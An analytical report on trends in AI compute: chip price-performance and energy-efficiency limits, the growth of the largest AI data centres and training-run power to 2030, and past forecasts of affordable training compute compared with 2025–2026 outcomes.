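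Recent data also allow a short test of the claim. A 2023 fit to the chart put the doubling time of computing per dollar at 0.93 years and falling. At that pace, a dollar should have bought at least 5.3 times as much computing at the end of 2025 as in the third quarter of 2023. In Epoch AI's data, it bought 2.7 times as much. The fit also implied a gain of around a thousandfold from 2023 to 2030, whereas growth of 49% a year would give a 16-fold gain.

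There are two reasonable defences of the curve. First, the chart follows the cheapest computing available, while Epoch AI averages over everything that buyers chose, including expensive NVIDIA chips. Second, the slowdown of the 2010s partly reflected a change in what chips were for, since the slow figures counted 32-bit operations just as designers were turning to shorter numbers. A 2019 analysis, which Epoch AI summarises, found a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit operations but 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step, though the shorter figure probably rests on only nine data points.

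That second reply also shows why the acceleration can't continue in the same way. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which chips already support, and two more would leave a single bit. A forecast of faster-than-exponential growth in the 2030s therefore has to assume some new kind of hardware, and the chart can't be used to predict what it would be or when it would arrive.

### How much efficiency remains

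Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing uses. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9×10^-21 joules. A 16-bit operation on an H100 takes about 7×10^-13 joules, enough to erase about 250 million bits at the minimum energy per bit.

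Real chips cannot get anywhere near that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how close they could come with present transistor technology, known as CMOS. They added up the two main uses of energy in a single 4-bit operation:

- **Transistors:** energy per switch × number of switches
- **Wires:** capacitance per metre × average length × number of wires × voltage²

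A transistor that switched at the Landauer minimum would flip at random from its own heat, so the estimate allows 10 to several hundred times that energy per switch. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in a given operation. That gives a lowest plausible value of 30 switches per operation. The highest value is set at 3,000 to cover control circuits and other overheads. For the wires, the estimate assumes that voltage could fall from today's 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

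They then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges and combined them. The central result was 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit for 16 bits is then 2.9×10^14 operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves.

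The table shows the dates implied by that gain, counting from the H100's release in 2022. The range in the last column covers one standard deviation either way.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to a 207-fold gain | Year of the limit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (leading chips, 16-bit) | 16 | 2038 | 2033–2043 |
| 26% (AI chips, 32-bit) | 23 | 2045 | 2038–2052 |
| 13% (H100 to B300, 8-bit) | 44 | 2066 | 2052–2079 |

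The assumption about bits also affects the date. In practice, halving the length of the numbers has usually doubled a chip's speed rather than quadrupled it. With 4-bit numbers, the B300 performs about 1.3×10^13 operations per joule, and the central limit is 370 times higher. If efficiency grows 40% a year from 2025, chips would reach that limit in about 18 years, in 2043.

Progress is likely to slow well before any of these dates, because the easier improvements come first. The energy used to charge wires is already hard to reduce. According to Ho and colleagues, the wires' capacitance per centimetre barely changed between 2007 and 2022, and the industry's 2022 roadmap projected no improvement for another 15 years. The roadmap projects that voltage will fall to 0.6 volts and transistor spacing from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If wire length shrinks in proportion to spacing, these changes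 together would cut the energy of charging a wire by a factor of only 1.7. If energy efficiency grew 40% a year from 2022 to 2037, it would improve by a factor of about 155. Almost all of that improvement would have to come from designs that switch fewer transistors and charge fewer wires for each operation.

Ho and colleagues' limit does not cover analogue chips, optical connections, chips that compute inside their memory, or reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy they store instead of turning it into heat. All of these exist in some form, but none has displaced ordinary chips in large-scale AI training.

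Energy efficiency will eventually limit price-performance as well, because even free chips would need electricity. The effect is still small. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's price. If price-performance keeps growing by 40% a year and efficiency by only 13%, five years of electricity will cost as much as the chip itself for hardware bought about 11 years later.

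### What peak speed leaves out

Memory, which often keeps chips below their peak speed, has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips each doubled only about every four years. Memory bandwidth per dollar has grown even more slowly, by about 8% a year since 2007 according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, partly because the fastest type, high-bandwidth memory, is expensive.

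Memory matters most for inference, the running of a finished model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must reread the model's parameters from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a trillion-parameter model on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading them once takes about 0.9 milliseconds, however fast the chips calculate. Each read can serve hundreds of users, but the chips must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. In this stage, moving data takes longer than calculating.

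A GB300 rack has 50% higher peak speed for 4-bit arithmetic and about 50% more memory than a GB200 rack, but the same memory bandwidth. It would count as 1.5 GB200 racks in a forecast based on peak operations per second, although it generates text little faster when bandwidth is the limit. Epoch AI estimated from 111 test runs that chips achieve about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth during inference. The bandwidth estimate includes the effect of delays between chips.

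In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by their speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the index's first result was that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before, probably because newer systems have larger memories and faster links.

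Peak speed therefore understated recent progress in running agents, even though memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic over the long term. Peak speed is a better guide to progress in training, because a training run processes many tokens at once and reuses each parameter it reads.

### Shortages, margins and prices

A chip's price, like a solar panel's, depends partly on the seller's margin, so price-performance can change even when the chips do not. NVIDIA's margin is large. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that electricity costs were becoming comparable to the marginal cost of manufacturing such hardware, which suggests that making one more H100 cost only a small fraction of its $30,000 price. Part of the difference pays for research and software, but stronger competition could still lower prices considerably without any technical progress. That gain would happen only once, so it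 could not be extrapolated as a trend.

A shortage has the opposite effect, and AI chips have been scarce. In 2025, advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory held back production more than the factories that print the processors did, according to a March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips.

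Despite the scarcity, Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell by 13% between 2023 and 2025, as buyers moved to newer models. Epoch AI assumes a constant price for most other chips, and its series ends in 2025, so a price rise in 2026 would not appear in it.

The argument for higher prices in 2026 is mostly about demand. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4×. It predicted that the best models would become more expensive to use and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. This forecast is about the price of using models and includes no record of what chips cost to buy or rent, but higher token prices would let chip sellers and cloud companies charge more. If price-performance normally improves by 40% a year, a 40% rise in chip prices would cancel a year of progress for buyers, even though new chips were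 faster.

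## The largest AI computing sites and projections to 2030

The largest AI sites have sped up much faster than the chips inside them because their owners have also installed more chips each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measures both effects and projects them to 2030.

### Five hundred AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues gathered data on 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one contiguous campus that can support training large models and has at least 1% of the speed of the leading system at the time. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

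The speed of these leading systems grew 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6× a year, contributing equally to the growth. The table shows the trends, the leading system of March 2025 (xAI's Colossus in Memphis) and the projection for the leading system of June 2030.

| | Growth per year | Colossus, March 2025 | Projection for June 2030 |
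|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 2.5× | 2×10^20 FLOP/s | 2×10^22 FLOP/s |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.9× | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0× | 300 megawatts | 9 gigawatts |

Compounding these rates from Colossus for five and a quarter years gives similar results, except for power, which reaches 11 gigawatts (GW). Calculating power as speed divided by energy efficiency, which improved 1.34× a year, gives 8 GW. The projected 9 GW is therefore uncertain by a gigawatt or two even if every trend continues.

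The projected totals for 2030 imply that each of the two million chips would have to be ten times as fast as an H100. Including its share of the other equipment, each would cost $100,000 and need 4.5 kilowatts, compared with $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts in Colossus. Such a chip would probably contain more than one die, as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips already do, so the amount of silicon would grow faster than the number of chips.

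Pilz and colleagues thought that chipmakers could probably supply the chips and investors the money. They expected power to be the main constraint, because 9 GW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial facility uses that much.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's and little of Google's, because Google rarely publicises where it installs its chips. Low coverage distorts the trend in the largest systems less than it distorts a world total, because the trend's slope would change only if some of the largest systems were missing. Some probably are, since the dataset includes only about half of the systems that developers used for the 25 largest training runs.

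The start year also affects the estimated growth rate. Leaving out several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend probably raised it. Including government and university systems lowered it, because their performance grew only 1.9× a year, compared with 2.7× for company-owned systems. Companies now own nearly all the largest sites, so 2.7× is probably the better rate to use for projections.

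### Power for the largest training runs

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) forecasts the power needed for a single training run rather than a site. Epoch AI prepared the forecast for EPRI, an American non-profit that researches electricity. The largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4–16 GW each, up from 100–150 megawatts (MW) in 2025.

The forecast divides growth in training compute by growth in energy efficiency and growth in run length, as in the opening section, but it doesn't simply extend all three past trends.

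| | Past growth per year | Assumed growth per year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Energy efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% |
| Length of training runs | 26–50% | 10–20% |

The lower efficiency figure, 33%, is the average of two past estimates. The higher figure adds one doubling of efficiency, spread over five years, from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training.

EPRI cites an estimate that no training run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who started later, with better chips and algorithms, could finish at the same time with a better model. If runs lengthened by 15% a year, they would go from about 100 days to about 200 by 2030.

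With the middle value for each of the three growth rates, power grows by a factor of 4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15), or 2.6× a year. Epoch AI also drew random values for the rates many times, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 2.2× to 2.9×. If all three assumed ranges are 90% intervals, about four-fifths of the variance comes from growth in training compute, so better data on chip efficiency would narrow the forecast very little.

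The forecast starts from a trend line that reaches about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth would raise that to 4.1 GW at 2.2× a year, or 16.4 GW at 2.9× a year. xAI trained its model Grok 3 at a site with about 150 MW of capacity, and starting from there would nearly double the forecast, to 8–31 GW. Epoch AI preferred a line through several leading models because a single run can be far above or below the trend.

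The weakest assumption is that the three growth rates are independent. If developers can't keep lengthening their runs, they might build bigger clusters to compensate, as the forecast assumes, or accept slower growth in compute. If they kept expanding power at the past rate of 2.2× a year, with efficiency and run length at their middle values, training compute would grow 3.6× a year, at the bottom of the assumed range. EPRI presents this past rate as a separate, more conservative forecast, which leads to about 4 GW in 2030.

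EPRI also doesn't model whether utilities could supply so much power, and says it is unclear whether a 10 GW training run will be feasible by 2030. The high end of the forecast is more than 1% of total US generating capacity.

### One run on several sites

A developer could split a 16 GW training run among several smaller sites. An 8 GW run, for example, could use four 2 GW campuses, each with its own grid connection. Splitting a run would not reduce the total electricity or number of chips it needs, but no single site would have to supply them all.

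The campuses have to exchange model updates throughout training. EPRI judges that signals travel fast enough for this to work in principle even across thousands of miles, but longer delays make training less efficient, and the links need a lot of new optical fibre. Google DeepMind has already trained its Gemini models across campuses, and Google has reportedly built clusters whose parts are 15 to 50 miles apart. That distance avoids the limits of a single grid connection, but the sites may still depend on the same utility or regional grid.

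In June 2026, Epoch AI still described training clusters that span several campuses as uncommon, and said developers had demonstrated them only below the largest scale. Companies keep building very large single campuses, perhaps because places with good grid connections are still available. Anthropic had expected a faster change, predicting in 2025 that the leading training runs of 2027 would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW, whereas EPRI forecasts 1–2 GW by 2028.

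A site can also be much larger than any run on it. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the largest company-owned systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, although Colossus was closer in size to the runs it hosted. Owners divide sites among users and tasks. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. The largest run can therefore use more or less power than the largest site.

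### The record since 2024

Epoch AI tracks which single site has the most computing capacity. The table shows most changes in the record. The last two rows use later updates, including *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI's page on that site's construction.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 200,000 |
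| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 |

In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the record up to May and found growth of 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months. The two later values for Colossus 2 fit this trend well. Growth from 100,000 to 1,475,000 over 27 months is also 3.3× a year.

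The fit uses only about ten points, all of them estimates. For most sites, Epoch AI infers power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, from permits and from company statements. It then converts power to computing capacity using the efficiency of the chips the owner mostly buys. The true capacity can be half or double the estimate based on cooling, depending on how fast the fans run. But in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right.

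To see how much these errors affect the growth rate, Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates 1,000 times and refitted the line each time. In 90% of the fits, capacity grew by between 2.3× and 5.1× a year. The capacity estimate for a record-holding site also tends to be slightly too high, because a site is more likely to hold the record if Epoch AI overestimates its capacity.

Colossus 2 is better documented than most sites because its owner's stock-market filing gives chip counts. Builders began clearing land in February 2025, and the first cluster, about 110,000 NVIDIA processors, was running by October. The owner added a second cluster of the same size by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more processors by mid-June.

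The record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is 2.3× a year, compared with 3.3× for the record for computing capacity. The ratio of these rates, which implies that energy efficiency improved by more than 40% a year, is misleading because different sites can hold the two records. The first phase of Colossus 1 needed about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, and Colossus 2 needs about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is an improvement of only 11% a year, close to the 13% a year from the H100 to the B300 with 8-bit numbers.

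Power figures are also easy to confuse, because some cover the whole facility and others cover only IT power, which includes the computers but not the cooling. Epoch AI puts the IT power of Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW in late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates a whole facility's power by multiplying its IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. Colossus 2 would therefore need about 1.7 GW in total. The ranking of the largest sites is also uncertain. Earlier in November, Epoch AI had New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2 on IT power, at 1,037 MW to 946 MW. About a fifth of Epoch AI's power estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

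### The 2025 projections against 2026

The next table starts from Colossus in March 2025, extends the trends of Pilz and colleagues about 1.7 years to November 2026, and compares the results with Colossus 2. The chip count for Colossus 2 assumes 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, as in the earlier phases. The cost assumes the same spending per H100-equivalent as in June.

| | Trend for November 2026 | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
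|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 9.5×10^20 FLOP/s | 1.46×10^21 FLOP/s | 1.5 |
| Number of chips | 440,000 | 580,000 | 1.3 |
| Power of the whole facility | 0.98 GW | 1.74 GW | 1.8 |
| Cost | $21 billion | $47 billion | 2.3 |

The largest site is about 50% faster than the trend implied. The gap in cost arises partly because Epoch AI includes buildings, while Pilz and colleagues count only hardware. The gap in power is probably real, because the chips in Colossus 2 are only slightly more efficient than the H100.

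Pilz and colleagues measured 16-bit speed and Epoch AI measures 8-bit speed, but this makes little difference to the comparison between the two sites, because both the H100 and the chips in Colossus 2 are about twice as fast with 8 bits as with 16. The format does affect the growth rate a forecaster would extend. When Pilz and colleagues used each company system's fastest format, speed grew 3.0× a year instead of 2.7×, partly because newer chips had added 8-bit arithmetic. Extending the 3.0× rate gives 1.3 million H100-equivalents for November 2026, fairly close to the actual 1.475 million. This agreement is partly luck, because the rate includes a one-time gain from adding 8-bit arithmetic, which could not recur between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

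The definition of a site matters much more. Pilz and colleagues count a system on a contiguous campus that can support large-scale training. Epoch AI groups buildings with the same owner or operator if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. The filing doesn't make clear how closely the clusters at Colossus 2 are linked. If the largest part that works as one machine were the expansion of 220,000 processors, it would have about 556,000 H100-equivalents, which would be 40% below the trend instead of 50% above it.

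EPRI's forecast is harder to check because developers rarely reveal how much power a run uses. Extending it from 80 MW at the start of 2025 gives 360–610 MW for the largest runs in late 2026. The five largest sites each have more IT power than that, so such runs are possible, but it is not publicly known whether anyone has carried one out. As of mid-2026, the largest known run was still Grok 4's, from 2025.

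Rapid growth since 2025 has made the projections for 2030 easier to reach. Record speed would have to grow 2.1× a year from Colossus 2 to reach 2×10^22 FLOP/s by June 2030, and facility power would have to grow 1.6× a year to reach 9 GW. Both rates are well below recent ones. The table shows projections from Colossus 2 if faster growth continues.

| Basis | Speed of the largest site in June 2030 (16-bit) | Power of the whole facility |
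|---|---|---|
| Original projection from 2025 | 2×10^22 FLOP/s | 9 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues' growth rates, starting from Colossus 2 | 4×10^22 FLOP/s | 20 GW |
| Growth of the record since 2024, starting from Colossus 2 | 10×10^22 FLOP/s | 32 GW |

Extrapolation stops being credible in the last row, where a single campus would need almost three times New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Growth almost certainly must slow, and the original 9 GW remains a reasonable central estimate if it does, but the trends don't show when that will happen.

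### The record and the world's chip supply

The world's supply of AI chips eventually limits the size of the largest site, just as it limits a single developer. The computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when NVIDIA began selling the H100 in large numbers, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull before NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin.

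These figures are for sales per quarter, whereas the total stock limits the record. If sales keep growing at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. When sales grow 2.5× a year, about 60% of the capacity ever sold is less than a year old. Estimates of the stock's growth have changed. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity was doubling every seven months, as fast as the single-site record. In November, Epoch AI put growth over the previous year at 2.6×, or a doubling about every nine months.

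The largest site has always held a small share of all AI compute. EPRI cites a stock of about 4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2024, so Colossus 1 held roughly 2.5% when it opened that September. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle held 2.4% of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold. If the stock grew 2.6× a year after that, it was close to 50 million in November 2026, and Colossus 2 held about 3%. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the whole of Colossus 2.

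The largest site's computing power can grow faster than the world's total for a while because owners can put a larger share of their chips in one place. If the largest site kept growing 3.3× a year and the world's total 2.5×, the site's share would rise by about a third each year, from 3% to 8% by mid-2030 and to 100% around 2039. The practical limit would come much earlier, because owners want chips in many places to serve customers, run experiments and protect themselves against a local power failure. If the owner of the largest site had a fifth of the world's chips, it would already have 40% of them on that one campus in 2030.

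The computing power of the largest AI site may not have grown faster than the overall supply of AI compute. Epoch AI's range for the largest site's growth, 2.3× to 5.1× a year, includes the supply's growth rate of 2.5×. The largest site's share of the supply hardly changed between September 2024 and the end of 2025.

Total power for AI has probably grown faster than EPRI expected. Its forecast started from 10 GW worldwide in 2025 and grew 60–70% a year to more than 100 GW in 2030, which implies about 25 GW in November 2026. By then, the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked had a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW. In September, 86 tracked sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the 99 sites hold about half, the world total is around 40 GW. Some of the gap may be because EPRI's starting estimate, which relied partly on chip sales up to mid-2024, was too low.

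The same coverage figures are a reason for caution about the record. In March 2026 the tracked sites held only 26% of world capacity, and much of the increase since then came from a wider search. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so it has probably found most of them, but it concentrates on the United States and could have missed a large site elsewhere.

### Planned sites

Forecasters can also look at what companies are building, and forecasts made this way have sometimes been very accurate. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the most computing capacity of any site in 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the site reached 1.475 million. Plans made in June 2026 for the rest of that year had more mixed results.

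| Site | Planned H100-equivalents | Planned date | Estimate in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | July 2026 | 1.475 million |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | 1.0 million | November 2026 | 1.019 million |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million | October 2026 | 770,000 |
| QTS, Cedar Rapids | 990,000 | November 2026 | Below 769,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 820,000 | June 2026 | 818,000 |
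| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 740,000 | June 2026 | 769,000 |

Two of the six sites were behind schedule less than six months after Epoch AI recorded the plans, although Cedar Rapids was only two weeks late at that point. Colossus 2 was far ahead because its owner kept expanding it. All six sites were easy to forecast because they were already under construction.

Plans for later years are less reliable. EPRI's August 2025 list included a $100 billion campus, discussed by Microsoft and OpenAI, that would have reached 5 GW by 2030. Microsoft may since have withdrawn, and OpenAI now uses the project's name, Stargate, for a group of sites with other partners. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana had no computing capacity in June 2026 but is scheduled to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A one-year delay would change the record for 2028 considerably.

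Even if a building opens on time, its computing capacity depends on which chips the owner installs. At an operating site, analysts can count the cooling equipment, and the number of chips is sometimes published. For a planned site, they infer the power from permits and drawings, then guess how efficient chips will be in 2028. Epoch AI therefore fits its trend only to operating sites. By default, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, and it postpones that date if cooling or power equipment is missing.

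Epoch AI lists a site only after construction has begun, so its list of plans can also make growth look too slow. The largest planned site on its November list is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which is due to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. If the record for power at a single site kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2, it would reach about 4,200 MW by then. Either the record's growth is about to slow, or somebody will have to expand an existing project or start a larger one very soon.

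The list provides almost no evidence for or against projections for 2030. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years, so builders may not break ground on the largest site of June 2030 until 2028.

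## Forecasts of how much training compute developers could afford

Construction plans cover only the next year or two. To look further ahead, forecasters ask how much computing developers could pay for, and multiply two trends:

training compute = operations per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Operations per dollar is the number of operations that each dollar spent buying or renting hardware delivers during training, after allowing for utilisation. Ajeya Cotra made a forecast of this kind in 2020, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI made one in 2023, and AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, included one in 2025. All three cover 2025 to 2027.

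### One training run and the whole compute bill

"Spending" can mean the cost of one training run or a company's whole compute bill, which is many times larger because it also covers serving users, experiments and smaller runs. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's is growing 3×.

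Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, but it can be roughly estimated. The largest run with a known compute estimate produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, nearly double the figure for Grok 4. OpenAI's fleet averaged roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents over 2025, so its $16 billion of spending works out at $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. An H100 performs 1.4×10^18 operations an hour with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, so a dollar bought about 7×10^17 operations. If the fleet quadruples in 2026, as Epoch AI expected, OpenAI's $50 billion of spending will buy about 9×10^17 operations per dollar.

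At those rates, GPT-6 Astra's training run cost $1.0–1.3 billion, or 2–3% of OpenAI's compute bill for 2026. The run would have occupied about 275,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. Training with 8-bit numbers would have roughly halved the cost.

About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate. The largest training run to date may therefore be bigger than GPT-6 Astra's, and a forecast that looks too high may be more accurate than it seems.

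### Cotra's forecast of 2020

Cotra's report, known as "biological anchors," estimated when developers could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. The name comes from its use of the human brain and evolution as guides to how much compute such a system would need. The affordability forecast starts in 2025, when a dollar buys 4×10^17 operations and spending on the largest training run is $1 billion. Operations per dollar then double every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years.

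Cotra modelled both trends with logistic curves, which look exponential at first and then level off. Operations per dollar level off after a millionfold improvement, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. In the forecast, spending levels off at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which grows 3% a year. Cotra chose that ceiling by comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each cost around 0.5% of US GDP for about four years, and judged that AI would be worth more.

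In 2020, it was bold to forecast a $1 billion training run within five years. The most expensive run in a published paper, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, had cost about $1 million. Cotra thought unpublished runs might cost two to eight times as much, so spending still had to grow at least 125-fold to reach $1 billion.

Multiplying the two trends gives growth of 1.87× a year, from 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025 to 7.5×10^26 in 2026 and 1.4×10^27 in 2027. Grok 4 used about 5×10^26 in 2025, and the forecast was about 20% too low in both years for which there is a record. A dollar bought more computing than Cotra expected and the largest run cost slightly less, so the two small errors partly offset each other.

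Cotra's 2022 revision, which raised operations per dollar for 2025 to 3.8×10^18, made her forecast less accurate. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists her reasons. Her reference chip was out of date, and its successor was two to three times as powerful. Large companies paid a half to a third of the rental prices she had used. Utilisation had risen from a third to about a half. Together these adjustments raise operations per dollar about ninefold. With $1 billion of spending, the revised forecast for 2025 is 3.8×10^27 FLOP, almost eight times what Grok 4 used.

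Whether the revision was right depends on which costs the price includes. Hadshar cites a 2023 Epoch AI estimate that hardware had already passed even the revised figure. That estimate probably reflects the price of chips alone, whereas what OpenAI pays also covers servers, networks, electricity and the profits of the companies that rent it capacity.

Hadshar mainly discusses a 2022 tournament in which about 30 superforecasters, people with a strong track record of prediction, answered similar questions. Their median forecast was that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, and that this cost would then double only every 8.4 years. Many of them took the current cost and added what Hadshar calls "a modest multiplier". They were about right on operations per dollar, but their forecast for 2026 comes to only 4×10^25 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the record. They underestimated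 the growth of spending, which was a much bigger mistake than any Cotra made about compute.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also concludes that Cotra was close on both price and spending. It finds that her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30% a year and later research estimated at about 200%. It also notes that she left out the length of training runs. A forecast of dollars per run implicitly includes length, since a run twice as long costs twice as much, but it doesn't show that spending has grown partly through longer runs, which can't continue. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that training runs for leading models will reach that length around 2027.

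### Cottier's forecast of 2023

Cottier estimated what past training runs had cost and extended the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covers 124 AI systems published between 2009 and 2022. For each one it calculates

cost = training compute / (price-performance × utilisation × working life of the chip)

Cottier assumed 35% utilisation and a two-year working life for the chips, and took price-performance from the trend for 470 graphics processors. The result covers only the chips' share of the cost of the final training run.

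The cost of a typical system grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1×. For the 25 systems that used unusually large amounts of compute, it grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6×. The slower rate depends heavily on a few expensive early systems, which flatten the trend line. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, cost an estimated $1.5 million, and no system cost more for about four years.

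Cottier's ceiling was $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. If costs followed the faster trend from Google's Minerva, the most expensive system of 2022 at $3.27 million, they would reach the ceiling in 2032. He considered this extrapolation naive because he expected spending growth to slow. His preferred forecast starts at $380 million in 2025, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion, and grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The cost is then $600 million in 2026 and $950 million in 2027, and it reaches the ceiling around 2040, with an interval from 2033 to 2062.

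By Cottier's formula, GPT-6 Astra's training run cost about $370 million. Cottier's preferred forecast for 2026 was about half that, while the naive forecast, which follows the faster trend from Minerva, gives almost exactly $370 million for September 2026. A year earlier, Grok 4 had cost much more than the same trend predicted. The slowdown Cottier expected in spending on the largest runs had therefore not happened by 2026, although two models are weak evidence.

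Converting his dollar figures into FLOP requires a price per operation. GPT-3 took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train, which cost $700,000 by this method. Extending the price trend from there gives 1.6×10^18 operations per dollar in 2025, more than twice what OpenAI seems to have got. The compute forecast is therefore too high, even though it了 rests on a spending forecast that was too low.

### AI 2027's forecast

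AI 2027 bases its forecast on the supply of chips rather than the cost of past training runs. It projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5× a year, so that company's compute will grow 3.4× a year. Because operations per dollar also grow about 1.4–1.5× a year, the company's compute bill grows more slowly, at roughly 2.4× a year, from $16 billion in 2025 to $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027.

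The forecast uses physical limits on chip production rather than a ceiling set as a share of GDP. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit growth in chip production to 1.65× a year, and after 2027 a shortage of factory capacity for processors slows it to about 1.25×.

The bill for 2025 matches OpenAI's exactly, and the one for 2026 is $10 billion below OpenAI's plan. The projected revenue for 2026, $45 billion, was also close. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in August at more than $40 billion.

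AI 2027 projected training runs that were much too large: 10^27 FLOP by May 2025, 4×10^27 by February 2026 and 2×10^28 by March 2027. By early December 2026, no known model had reached even the smallest of these. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether any model would pass 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. GPT-6 Astra, which did not yet exist at the time, falls about 6% short of that threshold.

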